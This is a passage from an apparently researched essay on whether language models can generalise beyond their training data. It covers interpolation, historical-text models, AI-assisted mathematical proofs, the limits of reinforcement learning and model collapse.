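Zahavy also says that ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, already require an abductive leap. His objection therefore depends more on the lack of physical simulation than on abduction in general. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation.

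### What counts as interpolation

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, describes a trained network in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* as a smooth surface fitted to its examples, which handles a new input by interpolating between nearby examples. On this account, deep learning copes well with inputs slightly different from familiar ones, while people can also cope with radically new ones through abstraction and reasoning.

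Saying that a model can only interpolate sets no clear limit unless "interpolation" is defined. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the usual geometric definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training examples. They argue that this almost never happens in high dimensions.

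This happens because a new point has many chances to be unusual. Suppose 1,000 examples each consist of 4,096 independent numbers. A new example is outside the hull if even one of its numbers is higher or lower than in all 1,000 examples. For each number, the chance of this is 2 in 1,001, so the chance that it happens for none of them is only about 0.03%.

Adding more examples does surprisingly little to bring new points inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, it takes roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them before a new point is likely to fall inside.

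| Dimensions | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 670,000 |
| 100 | About 11 trillion |
| 200 | About 6 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 | About 10^613 |

A low intrinsic dimension does not avoid the problem, because the convex hull depends on the linear dimension, which Lee and colleagues found grows with a model's width. So *The Novelty Horizon H_N* makes far too strong a version of the claim when it confines novelty to the hull. That version would rule out most of models' ordinary generalisation.

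Chollet uses "interpolation" differently, to mean movement along the surface. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a circle is off the circle, but the midpoint of the arc between them is on it. Similarly, averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge, while a path along the surface of digits passes through legible ones.

This definition is more reasonable but harder to test. If the surface is whatever the trained model has learned, every correct answer lies on it by definition, and the claim predicts nothing. To make a prediction, someone has to specify what the training data cover before testing the model, which researchers can do when they generate all the data themselves.

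### Experiments with known training data

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers with about 9.5 million parameters on the inputs and outputs of random mathematical functions. In one experiment, some training sequences came from linear functions and others from sine waves. Given a few examples from either class, the model recognised the class and predicted further values almost as well as a model trained on that class alone. Given a function that was part linear and part sine wave, it did badly unless one part dominated.

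This is a failure of simple recombination, but every function in the training data was purely one kind or the other, so the best predictor for those data was one that ruled out mixtures. Web text contains many things in combination, so a model trained on it has a much stronger basis for predicting new combinations.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They trained a very small model, with four layers and a width of 32, on strings of letters and two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other rotates the string. Applied in that order, they turn ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN.

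Zhao and colleagues tested a model on sequences of operations. It got every answer right on sequences it had trained on, 0.01% right on new sequences of familiar operations, and none right when the operations were unfamiliar. A model trained only on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer ones, and changing the prompt format lowered accuracy too. A small amount of extra training on the new sequences quickly fixed the failures. The researchers interpret this as the model extending its training distribution without learning to reason in general.

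*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results, also from small-scale experiments. It compares transformers with exact Bayesian inference on prompts outside the training distribution. The transformers were less likely to settle on a single component of the training mixture. They could also combine learned parts in new ways where Bayes' rule is undefined. For example, suppose a model of text has only two hypotheses, pure English and pure French. A sentence that mixes the two languages has zero probability under both, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, but a transformer still returns a prediction, and sometimes a sensible one.

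Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain this behaviour. It presumably also depends on the network's design or on how training adjusts the network. Misra's Bayesian measurements therefore give weaker support for his prediction, because a model can match Bayesian inference closely on familiar prompts but depart from it on unfamiliar ones.

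The three studies suggest that transformers can recombine what they have learned but that training doesn't guarantee it. They reveal little about where the limit lies for a large model. The difference in training data matters more here than the difference in size, because a few function classes or letter operations give a model hardly any evidence about how things combine.

### Models that know only the past

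The nearest thing to Misra's test is to train a model only on old text and test it on what came later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can come up with later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results for these tests.

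Levine and colleagues did run a more modest test of whether models that had never read about digital computers could write programs in Python. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understood inverse functions. The decoder is a recombination, but in a language that did not exist when the training text was written.

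In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. The cut-off suits a test of general relativity because special relativity was in print by then. The table gives their results for several models on two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25% right.

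| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Part of the gap comes from questions about modern subjects. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood, the gap between talkie and its modern counterpart roughly halved. Poor scans also hurt performance. Models trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained with the same compute on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

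Even so, TypewriterLM barely beats guessing on school science, so it would fail to discover general relativity whether or not Misra is right. Its training data also contained little physics. Books make up over 98% of the corpus, and Royal Society scientific papers make up 0.13%. The corpus is in English, while Einstein published mainly in German.

A success could also mislead, because modern facts get into old text through later introductions, footnotes and wrong dates. Despite filtering, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version of GPT-1900, reports that the standard base model was also trained on some text from after 1900. The stricter version's planned last stage is reinforcement learning for discovery. If people who know modern physics choose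 the rewards, they could steer a model towards the answer even when its training text contains nothing about it.

A modern model's apparent grasp of relativity is no substitute for such a test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of competing explanations from three episodes in the history of science and two invented ones. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's account of moving bodies rather than Hendrik Lorentz's, which kept the ether. It chose correctly 87% of the time with the original names and 48%, no better than chance, when the names were replaced. Relativity was the exception, at 100% in both conditions, because its formula is recognisable under any names. Without relativity, the model scored 17 out of 48 with replaced names.

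Recall cannot explain the whole difference, because the model also scored 83% on the two invented episodes when they kept their names. The names must have carried some information about the answer. Still, a model that cannot pick out an unfamiliar reinterpretation seems unlikely to invent one. The experiment used only one fairly small model, so larger models may do better.

Levine and colleagues estimate that well over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would make the test much fairer, but it would still be far weaker than the systems of 2026. Nobody can run Misra's experiment with unlimited computation, and there may never be enough old text to run it with a model as capable as today's best.

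### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems allow a test with modern data, as long as they were unsolved when the developers collected the training text, which can be hard to establish. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the list's keeper had marked problems as open when he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions. Later that year the company Harmonic reported that its system had proved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for over 30 years. The proof was valid, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers. The version the system proved therefore followed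 from a known result. This was a modest recombination, although experts had overlooked it for years.

The results of 2026 are harder to attribute to training data alone. Google DeepMind's systems solved nine open Erdős problems, including two that had gone unsolved for 56 years, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). They wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

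In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and selected the results the company considered significant. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the results.

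By late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, it is hard to tell which kinds of problem the model still cannot solve.

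Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure, which makes it less likely that people guided each proof. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the most striking results were exceptions. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, and people edited that manuscript for readability. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they seem too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for a person to have asked. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If they are right, the model chose some of the problems itself, and people often regard choosing problems as the creative part of research.

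It can be as hard to establish where an idea came from as whether it is correct. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that OpenAI had followed the same route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been taking with AI tools, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others allege that OpenAI used unpublished research, which OpenAI denies. If a model received the central idea from its users' notes, its solution would show technical skill but not the ability to find that idea itself.

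### A proof nobody yet understands

The most important case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. Independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs checked the steps. The certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised version that Alpöge also claims.

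The proof is therefore very likely correct, but its originality is not yet clear. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes an interview from March in which Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new type of mathematics would go beyond existing concepts, but Misra explicitly allows new connections. Alpöge's timeline mentions theta lifts, an established technique, and he credits Claude with choosing how long a chain of them to use, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). This suggests a new use of existing tools. But no human fully understands the proof yet, so mathematicians cannot rule out new concepts in it.

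Claude also did not do the work alone. Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and he says Claude then went beyond his own understanding of some of the mathematics. People could also have proved the hypothesis without AI, if the rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without it holds up. Mathematicians are still checking his 900-page draft.

Every proof in Lean is a deduction from axioms fixed in advance, so none of these results refutes Zahavy, who accepts that models can deduce. But they do show how much he and Misra have conceded. If recombining existing ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a model limited to existing concepts can still solve problems that mathematicians failed to solve for 167 years. The results do refute the stricter view that a model can only repeat its sources or make small variations on them. They are weaker evidence about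 pre-training alone, since systems like these also learn from rewards and use a lot of computation on each problem.

### New results and new theories in physics

Models have also produced new results in physics, the subject of Zahavy's claim. In early 2026 four physicists gave OpenAI's models a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal model proved it in 12 hours, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They had chosen a problem they understood well enough to state clearly, and the answer lies within an existing theory.

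In a larger test, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day (*GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике*, 2026). In several cases the researchers first marked its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. But the problems tested the application of known methods, which Misra and Zahavy expect models to do well.

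A November 2026 preprint comes closer to what they deny. In it, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposes a new approach to quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory. He used about 400 million tokens working with GPT-6 Astra. The paper describes gravity in empty space and claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinities. IO+ reports that another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, pointed to problems the AI had introduced, and that the critic Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt. Even if the calculations are correct, the paper would count against Zahavy only if the model, not Chandrasekaran, supplied the new physical assumptions.

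## Can rewards and generated data carry a model past its original data?

The systems behind the recent results in mathematics and physics learned from more than existing text. The argument for a bound assumes that a model learns from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own training examples, so the distribution changes as the model changes.

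One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, typically between four and 32.
2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
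4. Training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above average and lowers the probability of the others.

A model that solves every problem gets the highest possible score, whether or not its solutions resemble anything people have written.

The starting model still matters, because it produces the first attempts. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) analyse an idealised case in which training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives an answer probability q, the trained model gives it a probability proportional to q × e^(βR), where R is the reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, 1% of the starting model's answers are correct, and e^β is 1,000. The correct answers then have a combined weight of 10, against 0.99 for the wrong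 ones, so the trained model is right 91% of the time. The proportions among the correct answers stay the same, and an answer that started with zero probability would remain at zero.

### Possible answers and findable answers

In practice, no answer starts with a probability of exactly zero. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and so never returns zero.

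The practical limit is the number of attempts needed to find a success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. A solution that needs ten steps, each with a 10% chance of being right, turns up on average once in ten billion attempts.

Easier problems can let a model find such a solution. If the model could practise each step separately, it would need about ten attempts to find each one. If practice then raised its success rate on every step from 10% to 90%, its chance of completing the whole solution would rise from one in ten billion to 35%. GRPO depends on such intermediate problems because it learns from attempts that score above their group's average, and there are none when every attempt fails. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success.

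Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, to measure what solutions a model can find. For a problem the model solves at rate s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k. A benchmark score is the average over its problems, and the model with the better average at one attempt can have the worse average at many. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, while the trained model solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. The trained model averages 45% at one attempt, compared with 5% for the starting model, but as the number of attempts grows, its average approaches 50% while the starting model's approaches 100%.

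| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models, which had only been pre-trained, with versions that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all the benchmarks with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of problems with images gave similar results.

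They also followed Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

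Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but does not give it new ones. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts after distillation, in which it learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model.

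Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where guessing is much harder because a program has to pass a series of tests.

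There is less support for the stronger claim that the base model already contains every line of reasoning the trained model uses. The researchers showed that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they measured this on only two AIME problems. They also leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

### Longer training, and what it loses

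*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained with prolonged reinforcement learning can solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. The researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it with GRPO, using several measures to keep its attempts varied.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the model on puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection used in ProRL's training. The starting model often wrote its answers in a format the checker did not recognise, so they accepted more formats and allowed up to 16,384 attempts. The table shows six of the 15 tasks they report.

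| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts allowed | Starting model, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Colouring a 20-node graph | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| One-dimensional ARC puzzles | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Boxnet planning | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
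| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The starting model eventually caught up with ProRL on nine tasks, including dice. It overtook ProRL on three, and ProRL kept its lead on the other three. Boxnet is the best evidence for ProRL's claim, because ProRL's lead grew from 11 points at 1,024 attempts to 15 at 16,384. On the graph task, the starting model was still catching up when the test ended.

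Across all the benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Losses also exceeded gains in every other model tested, though the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model had only 23 losses and 16 gains, a difference that could easily be chance. A model may still be able to solve a question it never solved in testing, because after 8,192 failures one can be 95% confident only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 in 2,700.

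Training can improve a model substantially even when the starting model catches up given enough attempts. On the graph task, ProRL succeeded in one attempt almost as often as the starting model succeeded in at least one of 4,096 attempts. Getting a correct answer from the starting model would therefore mean generating all 4,096 and having a checker to identify which was right. So training can make a model much more useful without enabling it to solve any problem that the starting model could never have solved.

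Supervised training, in which the model learns to copy worked solutions, kept more of the rare successes than reinforcement learning did. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with each method. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised training scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). Before either kind of training, the model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so supervised training increased the share of problems it could solve in that many attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it.

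Part of the narrowing comes from the small number of attempts in each group. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often training changes a model without having seen a rare but correct approach. If a share μ of all attempts is correct, a share τ is correct by the rare approach, and a group has N attempts, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If half of a model's attempts at a problem are correct and 5% of all attempts are correct and use a rare approach, the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts but misses the rare approach is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. Each update on such a group can make the common solutions more likely and the rare one less likely. Plyusov and colleagues reduced this effect by giving less weight to problems that the model already solves often. With groups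 of eight, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%, without extra attempts.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, describe reinforcement learning as fundamentally bounded by the base model's existing output distribution. They add a stage before ordinary GRPO that lowers the probability of wrong solutions without showing the model the question. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.8% with GRPO alone to 57.5% for Qwen3-4B, and from 57.0% to 58.5% for Qwen3-8B. Both methods started from the same base models, so GRPO alone had not reached any limit those models impose.

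### New strategies from known parts

In all these experiments, a success might come from something similar in the pre-training text, which nobody can search completely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by generating all the pre-training data themselves.

The researchers used an artificial language with 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three fixed strings. For instance, the letter l can become dff, and dff can contract back to l. They pre-trained a 12-layer transformer on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to contract a string back to the letter it came from, using at most 256 tokens. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could have been rewarded even if its steps were invalid.

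At the first level of difficulty, the model could solve a problem within the limit by making one contraction at a time. Each level needed one more contraction than the last, so from the second level on, the model had to find shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a model can turn bae directly into a. The pre-training data contained no such shortcuts.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although its training had included only levels 1 to 3. Shortcuts that combine successive steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single contractions.

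The researchers compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy its own successful attempts. With that method, the model improved faster at first but then stalled, and it made many invalid steps. If an attempt reaches the right letter despite a mistake, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the mistake too. GRPO also uses failed attempts. It makes a kind of step more likely if the step appears in a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones, which tends to remove mistakes.

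Pre-training still determined which strategies could emerge. When the pre-training chains contained few consecutive contractions, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Adding more contractions without making them consecutive didn't help. The model apparently needed examples of sustained simplification before rewards could teach it to shorten the process.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried a similar task with a real language model, Qwen3-4B. They taught it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens. They tested it on four sets of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify gate by gate within that limit. The starting model rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the four sets within 16 attempts, and every step of its solutions was valid. It correctly used one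 shortcut that training had never required on seven of the nine circuits where it applied. It never used a structurally different shortcut that applied to 11 circuits.

These results are strong evidence against the view that rewards can only make a model produce complete solutions more often if it could already find them. They are more limited evidence about the confinement claim, because all the valid shortcuts combine rules that the model already knew and so are not new concepts in Misra's sense. The token limit also made the hard problems hard, and the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time with longer answers.

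### Ceilings in reinforcement learning curves

A model that can build new strategies might still stop improving as its developer adds computation. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the process with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after computation C, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to results on 1,000 problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the study's total GPU time as over 400,000 hours.

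Suppose a run starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and a B of 1, and reaches 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours. The next four doublings of computation would add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 points, so performance would clearly be saturating.

However, a fitted ceiling applies to a particular model and training recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A larger mixture-of-experts model, using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation, matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model. A developer whose run is levelling off can therefore change the recipe or the model instead of collecting new human text. The curve also has a ceiling built into its formula, like the S-shaped curves that Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted to test scores.

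A ceiling is hard to identify before a run gets near it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. Both fit the measured range with an average R² above 0.99, and the S-curve's plateau typically appears only far beyond the computation most projects can use. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the measured computation in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

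In the hypothetical run above, doubling the computation once is not enough to tell the two laws apart. A straight line through the midpoint predicts 46.9% after one doubling, while the S-curve predicts 46.7%. After four doublings, they predict 68% and 58%. Short runs therefore give little evidence of how high the ceiling is.

### What generated text can add

Developers also train models on text that other models, or earlier versions of the same model, have written. A result in information theory called the data-processing inequality seems to show that this cannot help. Let X be the source a model is supposed to learn about, Y the original training text and Z new text generated from Y alone. Then

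I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the mutual information, or how many bits one thing reveals about another. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, gets 53 heads, and programs a computer to simulate a million tosses with a 53% chance of heads. The simulated tosses reveal the figure of 53% very precisely, but they contain no further evidence about whether the coin is fair.

The inequality holds only if Z depends on X through Y alone, so any check that draws on something outside the text can add information. The check might be a laboratory measurement, a person's judgement or running a program on a real machine. If it accepts one sample in 1,024, it can add up to 10 bits per accepted sample, because 1,024 is 2^10. A faulty check adds less. If one sample in 1,024 is correct, and the check accepts every correct sample but also 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted samples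 are correct.

The inequality concerns the information that a learner with unlimited computation could extract from data. A proof checker would add nothing for such a learner, since its verdicts follow from axioms and rules that the original text already contains. A learner with limited computation can still learn from those verdicts, just as chess players learn from studying games even though the rules fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position.

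*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computation can take from data. Among all programs that run within a set time, it selects the one that minimises the sum of the program's length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits measure what still looks random to the learner. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has very little epiplexity, because a limited learner sees only noise. A collection of well-played chess games can have much more epiplexity than the rules of chess. A computation can therefore increase the information available to a limited learner, even if an unlimited one would gain nothing.

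DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play, learned only from its own games, and became stronger than any human player. Yue and colleagues point out that language offers vastly more possible moves than Go, so a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. It needs pre-training to make its first attempts reasonable, but pre-training may also keep its later attempts close to familiar ones. No amount of computation can supply facts that do not follow from information the model already has, such as the result of yesterday's football match.

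### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Generated text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive or meaningless text. Keeping 10% of the original data in each generation greatly reduced the damage.

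Rare content is lost early because a finite sample can miss it. A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model trained on a sample without the pattern may never produce it, and then later models can't learn it from the generated text. GRPO's small groups lose rare solutions for much the same reason.

Errors also accumulate across generations of models. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample of fixed size, then produces the next generation's sample. If new data replace the old, every generation adds a new sampling error to those it inherits. If each generation keeps all earlier data, including the original sample, the i-th new error has only 1/i of its usual effect. The total squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

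| Generation | Squared error if new data replace old | Squared error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same kind of limit for linear regression and found in experiments that accumulating data also prevented collapse in language models. But the error in the table never falls below its starting value of 1. Keeping the original data prevents collapse, but it does not make unchecked output a source of new knowledge, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality.

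Generated text can improve a model only if it comes from a stronger model, passes a reliable check or works out consequences that the model could not already reach. The check also has to cover what the model is meant to learn. In the artificial language, rejection fine-tuning used only attempts with the correct final letter, but it still taught the model invalid steps. Developers can write much better checks for proofs and programs than for history or literary criticism, where no automatic test can reliably tell a sound argument from a merely fluent one.

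## Have the abilities of deployed systems levelled off?

Developers can use reinforcement learning, generated data and longer reasoning to improve a system even when extra pre-training brings diminishing gains. A deployed system's test scores reflect the combined effect of pre-training and these other methods. Since late 2024, several people have cited such scores, or reports of disappointing models, to argue that progress is stalling. Most of these claims are now old enough to check against later results.

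### The disappointing models of 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that leading AI companies were having trouble with their next models, as Chang and Ke noted in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Bloomberg's story, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, relied on unnamed insiders. They said that OpenAI's new model, Orion, did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly for lack of coding data, and that it was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. The story also reported that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

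Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). A month later he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (Dastin, 2024). His reason was that computing power keeps growing, but the supply of text is limited because "we have but one internet" (quoted in The Decoder). Running out of new text doesn't imply that models have already learned the structure of the text they have.

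None of these reports included a loss curve, so outsiders could not compare the models' loss with the scaling law's forecast. A model can disappoint because its loss is higher than predicted, which would be early saturation. It can also disappoint because it reaches the predicted loss but is less capable than its developers hoped, or because the extra ability doesn't justify the cost.

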